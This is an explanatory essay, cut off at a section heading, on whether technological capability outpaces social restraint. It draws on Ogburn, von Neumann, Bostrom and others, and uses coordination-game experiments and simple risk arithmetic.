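# Does technology outrun social restraint? Coordination failure as a cause of civilisational collapse

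## What the argument claims and where it came from

According to this theory, civilisations could fail because technology outruns social restraint. People gain power over their surroundings quickly, because each invention makes others easier, but the laws, treaties, norms and habits that keep this power safe take far longer to build. If restraint keeps lagging, many people may get a destructive tool before societies have agreed on limits to its use, and those societies may never recover from the damage. The idea goes back at least to the American sociologist William F. Ogburn, who wrote in 1922 about factories and forests. Later writers applied it to nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI).

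### Terms and premises

Capability means what people can do with available technology, including harm. Restraint means the laws, treaties, norms, policing and self-control that keep people from using a capability harmfully. A vaccine counts as capability just as an engineered virus does, so capability can grow without the world becoming more dangerous.

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries about one in his own industry. Anthropic runs filters to block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, and for some of its models they account for close to 5% of running costs. Any company can save that money by dropping its filters, but if all of them do, they all face a higher risk of an attack that none of them wants. Some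 delays in restraint happen instead because one side profits from the delay. Those are conflicts of interest, and ending them may depend more on a vote or a court ruling than on a better agreement.

Civilisational collapse means a large and lasting loss of population, political order and economic capacity, up to and including extinction. By that standard, even very large disasters usually do not count as collapse.

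The argument runs in five steps, the last of which is its conclusion:

1. Capability grows quickly and cumulatively, because inventors build on what earlier inventors left them.
2. Restraint grows slowly.
3. Destructive tools become cheaper and easier to use, so that smaller and smaller groups can get hold of them.
4. Restraint requires agreement among parties who each have some reason to defect, that is, to break the agreement while others keep it.
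5. At some point, therefore, harm exceeds what society can absorb, and civilisation collapses.

Proponents argue that invention has been fast and restraint slow in the past, and that both patterns will continue. A long stall in invention would count against step 1, and some people think they have seen one. In a discussion below Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), the blog's editor, Larry Kummer, held that technology had advanced vastly more between 1877 and 1947 than in the seventy years after. Amodei, by contrast, describes rapid progress in AI. He reports that systems that had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic three years earlier were, by January 2026, writing almost all the code of some of the strongest engineers he knew. Both observations can be true because progress is uneven, so the premise needs checking one technology at a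 time. The best evidence against the claim that restraint is slow would be technologies that people agreed to limit before any serious harm, or within a few years of it.

Step 3 is partly history and mostly forecast. It concerns small-group access, the point at which individuals or small groups, and not only states, can use a destructive capability. A dangerous technology that remained limited to states for generations would count against it. Step 4 is about incentives and can be tested against past and present agreements. Treaties that held even though members could have gained by cheating would weaken it, as would restraints that one party could impose alone.

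The conclusion is about the future, unless the Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan was right that some early societies already destroyed themselves in this way. No observation can disprove it while civilisation lasts, and survival so far is weak evidence against it because only survivors can look back. It would be better evidence against it if the lag between technology and social restraint shortened as technologies grew more powerful. The conclusion also assumes that the means of protection and recovery grow more slowly than the means of attack, though its proponents often don't state this. Amodei thinks this is true of biology and is more hopeful about defence in computer security.

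### Lag, widening lag and collapse

Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one: that restraint lags behind capability, that the lag is growing, and that it will end in collapse. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Restraint could trail every new technology by twenty years indefinitely, which would be harmful but stable. The lag could also grow in technologies that do little harm.

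Collapse is possible even if a society gets faster at restraining new technologies. The damage a technology does before it is restrained is roughly the harm per year multiplied by the number of years. If a society cuts this lag from fifty years to ten, but the technology of the day does twenty times as much harm each year, the total damage is four times what it was.

The website Erasmatazz claims without qualification that civilisations collapse because change comes faster than they can respond to it. The same page gives the most common counterargument, that nobody knows the structure of every possible civilisation, and one might hold technological change to a pace it can manage or adapt fast enough to cope with any pace. On this view, restraint can lag behind technology, but the lag need not be fatal, and most of the people who made the idea famous would have agreed.

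### From Ogburn to Amodei

Ogburn split culture into material things, such as machines, houses and raw materials, and the "adaptive culture" of customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to them. He argued that material things usually change first and that the adjustment follows after a delay, which he called "cultural lag". The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* describes his best-known example, the motor car. Cars could soon travel much faster than before, but the customs of road building took time to catch up. Invention speeds up because inventors combine existing elements, and the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that the number of possible combinations rises with the number of elements. Going from ten elements to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

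Ogburn's account of cultural lag gave the argument its first two premises. He also thought the lag would widen, because unsolved adjustments would pile up if inventions kept accelerating. He expected the result to be revolution, a wholesale replacement of outdated institutions, but he warned that his analysis was too rough for definite prediction. He also allowed that people could adapt before a material change arrived if they planned enough, and he later cited India in the early years of Buddhism as a place where religion had driven change in the rest of culture.

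In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) argued that even if societies had always lagged behind technology, they could come to grief now because the world had run out of room. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to build the American hydrogen bomb, reasoned that human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so faster machines had mainly led people to operate over larger areas instead of finishing sooner. The spread of industry and states into new territory had relieved the tensions that technology caused, but by the 1950s the areas affected were approaching the size of the earth. In war, he feared, even a minor nuclear invention could be decisive before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

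In a part of the essay that Fabius Maximus reprints with comments, von Neumann explained why a ban on dangerous technologies would fail. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that any separation between them would break down within a decade, and anyone who cheated would gain a military advantage. Only a worldwide authority could enforce the ban, and a world able to set one up would already have solved its international problems. He thought people would accept such a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened. Even the recent wars had not been enough, since the industrial way of life had recovered even in the worst-hit areas. This is the most severe form of the fourth premise. But the recovery also counts against the conclusion, because it shows industrial societies recovering from enormous harm.

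Von Neumann did not predict collapse. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he recommended patience and day-to-day judgement. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* includes his most hopeful answer, that humans seem to have a "congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". His more specific forecasts show the risk of extrapolation. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale by then. Neither happened, and Kummer notes that nuclear weapons spread less than people in the 1950s had expected.

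The astronomer Carl Sagan recast the problem as a stage of development that a civilisation might or might not survive. According to Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*, he wrote in *Smithsonian* magazine in 1978 that a single message from space would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". The line also appears with his essay in Cosmic Search, where he conceded that scientists knew very little about how long technical civilisations last. By *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he thought survival depended on restraint. In a passage quoted in Stafforini's *Fermi paradox*, he wrote that some civilisations place limits on what their members may do and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others perish. In a commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, transcribed in *Our Technological Adolescence*, he welcomed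 the fall of walls between hostile ideologies since 1980. If he was right about that change, the gap between technology and restraint can narrow.

Ogburn, von Neumann and Sagan all wrote about societies and states. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the concern to individuals in a 2000 essay. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale work. With genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, he argued, knowledge alone would be enough to cause harm, and products that copy themselves could multiply the damage. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. The argument's third premise comes from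 Joy's essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later took up the same worry in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Joy also thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could make almost any product cheaply, would come within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the British astronomer Martin Rees (2003) warned that 21st-century technology might threaten civilisation, and in his book *Our Final Hour* he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. Even odds work out to a risk of about 0.7% a year if spread evenly over the years that remained. A review in the South China Morning Post lists his reasons. Science was putting more power in the hands of individuals, and societies were becoming more vulnerable as they came to depend more on technology and on one another.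 This growing dependence matters for step 5 because it lowers the amount of harm a society can absorb. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review under the book's British title, calls the even odds "pretty much guesswork". That seems fair, since Rees's reasons support a rising risk but not any particular percentage. In a later *Sunday Times* interview on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, he described a difficulty with restraint, which is that governments face a tension between security and liberty once small groups can do harm across the globe.

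The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the idea its most quotable form. At a Harvard event in September 2009, the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson said yes, if people were honest and smart, but added that the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* reports the exchange, and Harvard Gazette's *Settle down, warns E.O. Wilson* (2010) reports that he repeated the thought the next spring in a lecture on species loss. The two parts of restraint in Wilson's line change at different speeds, since emotions change by evolution and people can rewrite institutions. Ogburn had already considered the emotional half in 1922, as a picture of cave men trying to live in a modern city, and found it weaker than it sounds, because even if human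 nature cannot change quickly, people can change their culture to suit it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), described the gap as one between humanity's power and its wisdom, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in six. By this he meant extinction or a loss from which humanity could never recover. This is narrower than Rees's definition, which also includes a collapse from which civilisation later recovers.

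Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence, and it quotes Joy on the power of extreme individuals. Amodei adds a technology that could itself supply, very quickly, the expertise a malicious person lacks. He describes AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and thinks they could be as little as one to two years away.

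Amodei builds and sells AI, which gives him unusual knowledge of it and a commercial interest in people believing it both powerful and manageable. He rejects the argument's conclusion outright. He considers the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. However, he doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He sees some chance of global restraint in one narrow area, biological weapons, because he thinks even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

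### Four facts for comparing cases

Ogburn tested his idea by dating the start and end of a lag. The same method works for muskets, dynamite, nuclear weapons, whaling, the ozone layer, engineered pathogens and AI, given four facts about each: when the tool became widely available, when it first did serious harm, when a restraint measurably reduced that harm, and how much damage it did in between. The restraint lag runs from the first serious harm to the measurable reduction. The date of wide availability shows how much warning people had. The lag ends in the year harm fell, not the year a law was signed, because a law that everyone ignores does not reduce harm. The damage matters as well as the dates because a short lag can do more damage than a long one.

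Ogburn's main case was accidents in American industry, and it shows how uncertain such figures can be. He judged that industry had grown enough by some time between 1850 and 1870 for injured workers to need a compensation scheme. Five states had general compensation laws in force at the beginning of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by 1921. He took 1915 as the date of the change, giving a lag of about half a century. To estimate the damage, he applied a recent accident rate, roughly one death a year for every thousand men employed, to the years from 1870 to 1910. The result was 300,000 deaths and 9 million injuries that disabled a worker for four weeks or longer. Nobody had counted the early accidents, so the true rate may have been higher or lower.

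Ogburn dates the end of the lag to the spread of compensation laws. He believed the laws also reduced accidents, because employers now had to pay for them, but he did not use a fall in deaths to date the end of the lag. By that stricter measure, it may have lasted longer. The delay was also not clearly a coordination failure, because employers avoided much of the cost of injuries while it lasted. Politics mattered as well as machinery, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, about thirty years before most American states. Between 1906 and 1910, the United States had nearly twice as many fatal accidents per head as Germany, a difference Ogburn attributed only partly to the lack of compensation laws.

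## Why restraint might develop more slowly than technology

Germany and the United States used much the same factory machines but adopted workers' compensation decades apart, so the pace of invention cannot by itself explain why restraint lags behind technology. Writers who think restraint is naturally slow look for the cause in how groups make decisions, and some look for it in human nature.

### One person can invent, but many must agree

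In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, partly for hunting. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not. Austin needed nobody's consent, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, use the case to show how one person's decision can commit everyone else to its consequences.

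Rules usually need many parties to agree, and when a rule needs everyone, a single member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If ten governments each have a 90% chance of ratifying, and they decide independently, all ten will ratify only 35% of the time. The true odds are often better, because real governments influence one another and many treaties take effect with fewer members. Still, each additional party whose consent a rule needs makes it more likely to fail.

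Agreement also takes time that better machines do not shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while human thought and official timetables do not. The US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Officials can shorten a notice period more easily than the time people need to think. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help people coordinate, which may speed up agreement, but they doubt it will keep up with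 technology.

### Rules that wait for harm

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs and habits depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Politics adds to the delay, because forecasts rarely move legislators to act the way identifiable victims do.

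The US Congress required proof of drug safety only after a disaster, but its rule also covered drugs that nobody had yet invented. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In the early 1960s, a government reviewer used that power to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market. Once an approval system exists, a new lag begins only when a product fits none of the existing categories.

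### Racing

People may also see a danger clearly, agree about it, and still not hold back. Suppose two companies are developing the same risky product for a market worth 10. Each can test carefully or rush. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. A company that rushes alone takes 8 and leaves its rival 2. Every rushed product also costs each company 2 in expected losses from accidents, because an accident turns the public against the whole industry.

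| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better to rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful, which is a coordination failure. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

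Now suppose scientists discover that accidents are worse than anyone thought, so that each rushed product costs each company 2.9 instead of 2, and both companies believe them. A company still earns more by rushing than by being careful if its rival is careful (5.1 rather than 5), and loses slightly less if its rival rushes (0.8 rather than 0.9). Both therefore still rush, and both are now worse off than if they had left the business. The warning would change their behaviour only if each company's own share of the damage from its rushed product exceeded 3, the value of the extra market it wins by rushing. With the original numbers, any reliable fine above 1 for rushing would make care the better choice for both.

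Repeated competition can discourage rushing as a fine would. A company that rushes gains 1 today, but if its rival responds by rushing in every later round, the company loses 4 in each of them. With these payoffs, being careful is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one in five. Long-standing rivals can therefore restrain each other without any authority above them, unless one of them thinks the next round will settle the contest, as von Neumann feared might happen with nuclear weapons.

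### Thresholds and free riders

In larger groups the usual temptation is to free ride, letting others provide a protection that everyone enjoys. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), using 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game. Of the ten groups that played each version, five reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%.

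A student who paid the fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If everyone paid nothing, each student could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Groups facing a 10% risk could therefore expect to do better by not paying, so their failure to reach the target was not a coordination failure. Groups facing a 90% risk could expect to keep five times as much if everyone paid a fair share, yet half of them still missed the target. Students contributed more when they were told the risk was high, but often not enough.

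Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again. That is encouraging when a society can survive a harm and face it repeatedly, as with industrial accidents.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be from uncertainty about how much effort would prevent it. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a single game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each group member. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed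 a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, each student has a reason to contribute. If all ten students buy 15 chips, each finishes with €32.50. A student who buys none while the other nine buy 15 finishes with €22.75, because the group falls short and everyone loses €15. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* sets out the same logic in theory, with the threat of natural catastrophe enforcing the agreement.

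This incentive to cooperate disappears when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. The group does best by buying 200 chips, which leaves each student with €30. But a student who then skips the ten expensive chips saves €10. Doing so loses them 50 cents in shared benefits and raises their risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an average loss of €1.50. They come out €8 ahead on average, and every other student has the same incentive to skip theirs.

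| What the students knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold at which it began roughly halved contributions, even though students facing it proposed higher targets. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas about four in five bought fewer when it was unknown. Theory predicted that students facing an unknown threshold would buy no chips at all. They did buy some, but still failed every time. In each of the two failures with a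 known threshold, one student broke a pledge and cost the other nine their money.

### How precise a warning has to be

If cooperation fails because people don't know where the danger begins, better science might help. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. They narrowed the range of possible thresholds in steps. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160. Four in ten groups would have avoided it when the range was 145 to 155.

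Those students knew the range from the start, whereas a real warning arrives after people have settled into their habits. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore gave the warning halfway through a ten-round game. Their 240 participants played in groups of six with $40 each. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. When a surprise announcement narrowed the range to $84–156, the chance was 38%, and when it narrowed the range to $108–132, the chance was 61%. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could easily be random variation.

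Even the precise warning did not make people cautious. A group could have made itself completely safe by collecting $132, or $22 per person, but only two groups in ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, accepting a substantial risk of losing nearly everything to save $2 each.

Games like these can isolate a cause, because the groups differ only in what the experimenters tell them. Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned the climate to their students, so the result should hold for any danger with an unknown threshold. But the size of the effect may be different for states. Groups facing an uncertain threshold nearly always failed in the single-round game but failed much less often over ten rounds, and states deal with one another for centuries. States also differ in power and answer to voters. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*,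 made the game slightly more realistic by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three.

The most important difference is that states can change the rules of the game, while students have to accept them. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that states do this. For example, a treaty can restrict trade with countries that stay outside, as the ozone treaty did, so that joining is in a country's interest once enough others have joined. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fear of an uncertain disaster is a weak basis for cooperation, but they do little to show that states cannot find a stronger one.

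### One dissenter among many

Racing and free riding depend on self-interest, but Bostrom and colleagues described how restraint can also fail when everyone means well. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus, and each will take it if they privately judge that it would do more good than harm. These judgments contain errors, so the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is far too optimistic. That person takes the step, and everyone is affected even if all the others hold back.

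The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

If each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the step has a true value of −1 and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%, and the chance that someone acts rises from about 50% with four people to 82% with ten and 97% with twenty, even though no individual has become more reckless.

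Simple procedures remove most of the problem. If five people act alone, the chance that at least one takes a mistaken step is 58%, but a majority vote that all five respect cuts it to 3%. People who cannot consult one another can instead demand stronger evidence before acting, and should demand more when more people could act. These remedies work only if everyone adopts them. The calculation also assumes independent errors. If all five people read the same reports and make the same mistake, the risk from acting alone is lower, but voting reduces it less.

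History seems to count against this argument, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Galileo defied the Church, and many valuable discoveries came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations. Scholars in the past may have been far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone helped to correct this, or humanity may have been lucky. The first explanation is plausible for ideas, which people can discuss and reject. But a good average record is little reassurance about an irreversible step, since one such mistake could outweigh many successes.

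### Minds made for small groups

For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, argue that human moral feelings are still suited to life in such groups. People care most about family and friends, and more about next year than the next century. They feel much less guilty about harm when millions of others contribute to it than when they cause it alone. A herdsman who shares a pasture with a few neighbours will limit his herd if he trusts them to do the same, but in a large population trust is weaker, cheats are harder to spot, and shame is less of a deterrent. Savulescu and Persson conclude that researchers should look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen moral motivation, although they concede that these may come too late or never.

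Part of Persson and Savulescu's case in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many, because a person can save lives only by being in the right place when something threatens them. More generally, keeping someone alive means maintaining countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to kill.

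The philosopher John Harris called Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good "manifestly absurd". His main counterexamples in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) are a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people, and vaccination. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the benefits of the vaccination campaign that eradicated it keep growing. Persson and Savulescu replied that the campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, while a few people releasing the virus at major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

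A lone person with no special training can usually destroy more than they can save, but organised societies can save people on an enormous scale, as they did by eradicating smallpox. The asymmetry between destroying and saving is therefore a reason to worry about individuals with powerful tools, but it does not prove that defence must lose.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan dispute the claim about human nature. They hold that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response to threat, like the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator. Where people are safe and prosperous, they say, moral concern widens, and they cite human rights and animal welfare laws. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, reply that this doesn't explain why parents favour their own children even when no outsider threatens them, or why people everywhere neglect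 the distant future. They also note that Europe's farms kill billions of animals even though its laws declare full regard for animals' welfare.

According to the book that contains Powell and Buchanan's chapter *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress*, the conditions that support wider concern can erode before anyone notices. If fear narrows sympathy, a dangerous technology could weaken the cooperation needed to control it. Still, psychology explains less than Savulescu and Persson suggest. In 1884 Germany had workers' compensation and the United States did not, although Germans and Americans had the same evolved minds.

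### Are institutions really slower?

Legal scholars call the gap between invention and regulation the "pacing problem". Some technical progress is very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Comparing this rate with the rate at which laws improve means little, because nobody has a unit that measures both algorithms and statutes.

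Measured in years, technology often spreads slowly too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Ogburn estimated a lag of about half a century for workers' compensation in America. The comparison is rough because the two periods start from different events, but it does not suggest that technology spreads quickly while institutions stay the same. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner. If rule-making has not sped up to match, countries have less time to complete it before a new technology arrives.

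*The pace of modern culture* (Lambert et al., 2020) measured change in pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars, and found rates comparable to those of many animal populations. This undermines the common view that culture changes much faster than biology. It does not settle whether restraint develops more slowly than technology, because the study measured neither laws nor the destructive power of weapons, and a small change in design can greatly alter what a weapon can do.

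The best-known collection of cases of delayed regulation is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). One case is asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful. Britain introduced its first rules on dust in asbestos factories 33 years later and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The agency chose its cases because people had ignored warnings, so they show how long delay can last but not how long it usually lasts. Asbestos is also a better example of a conflict of interest than of a coordination failure, because manufacturers profited while workers fell ill.

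The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thinks the complaint that "law lags behind technology" is too general to be useful. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she separates several problems that it combines. Sometimes a new activity needs a new rule. In other cases it is unclear how an old rule applies, or the rule covers too much or too little, or its original purpose has disappeared. Often there is no gap; a law against murder, for example, covers killing with a weapon its drafters never imagined. Her objection weakens any claim about law as a whole, but it leaves open the narrower claim that some destructive tools need new restraints, and that existing law, which mostly punishes people afterwards, is a poor defence against harm too large to repair.

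The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the pessimism about free riders. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without state control or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule that was easy to check and hard to evade barred villagers from sending more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The successful communities knew who their members were, watched one another, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. Ostrom also described communities that failed, so she was not claiming that cooperation comes naturally.

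The villagers Elinor Ostrom studied had the same moral psychology as everyone else, and they avoided the tragedy of the commons by changing the rules. But they knew their neighbours, expected to deal with them for life, and could survive a few mistakes. In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, began working out a fair way to share the best fishing spots. It took them more than ten years of trial and error to succeed.

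## How speed and wide access to dangerous tools change the risk

The fishers of Alanya could spend ten years on trial and error because a bad season did not end the fishery. Nobody can learn that way about a tool that one person could use to do irreparable damage. The danger from such a tool depends on how many people have it, how likely each of them is to use it, and how long society stays exposed.

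### Small chances, many people

Suppose *N* people each have a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that none of them does so in *T* years is about exp(−*qNT*), which is *e* (roughly 2.718) raised to the power −*qNT*. The product *qN* is the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a catastrophe given that none has occurred so far.

If 30,000 people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the hazard rate is 0.3% a year. Over a century the exponent is −0.3, which leaves a 74% chance of no catastrophe and a 26% chance of at least one. These people would be extraordinarily peaceful, since each would take ten million years to act, on average. If a hundred times as many people had the same means and temperament, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 26% every year. The average wait for a catastrophe would be just over three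 years, and the chance of a century without one would be about one in ten trillion.

Odds that extreme depend on three assumptions: that people act independently, that *q* stays the same, and that nobody defends against them.

The risks from different people are not independent if they share an unknown, such as whether the weapon works as feared. If there is an even chance that *q* is zero for everybody, the total risk cannot exceed 50%, however many people have access. If an attack takes five people, the risk depends on how many willing teams can form, which is probably far smaller than the number of individuals.

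Changes in the hazard rate over time matter even more. If the rate starts at 0.3% a year and halves every ten years, the total risk over a century is about 4% and hardly grows after that. If the rate instead doubles every ten years, because access spreads or attackers copy one another, the total risk passes 50% after about 41 years.

Defence reduces *q* by the share of attacks it stops. To cancel out a hundredfold increase in the number of capable people, it has to stop 99% of attempts. With 3 million capable people, a defence that stopped 90% would still leave a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.

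### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, who had earlier described the unilateralist's curse, built a theory on this kind of arithmetic in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

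Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish, but he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but too much of both already existed.

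From this Bostrom derives his hypothesis. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
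- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and people might reasonably accept those to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction.

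Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to create this danger. If a billion people could build a bomb and one in ten million did so each year, the world would lose about a hundred cities a year, although no single attacker could destroy civilisation. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if those five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

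A Type-1 disaster is an unusual coordination failure because the attacker gets the outcome he wants. Everyone else failed to coordinate, though they would all have been better off paying for protection. Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities are closer to races and to free riding on a commons. Ordinary motives are enough to cause these disasters, as when whichever state strikes first wins a nuclear war, or when billions of people each do slight damage that adds up to ruin.

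Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His "easy nukes" example cannot settle whether it is true, because nuclear bombs are in fact hard to build. But the example does show that human foresight is not what made them hard to build.

### Policing everyone

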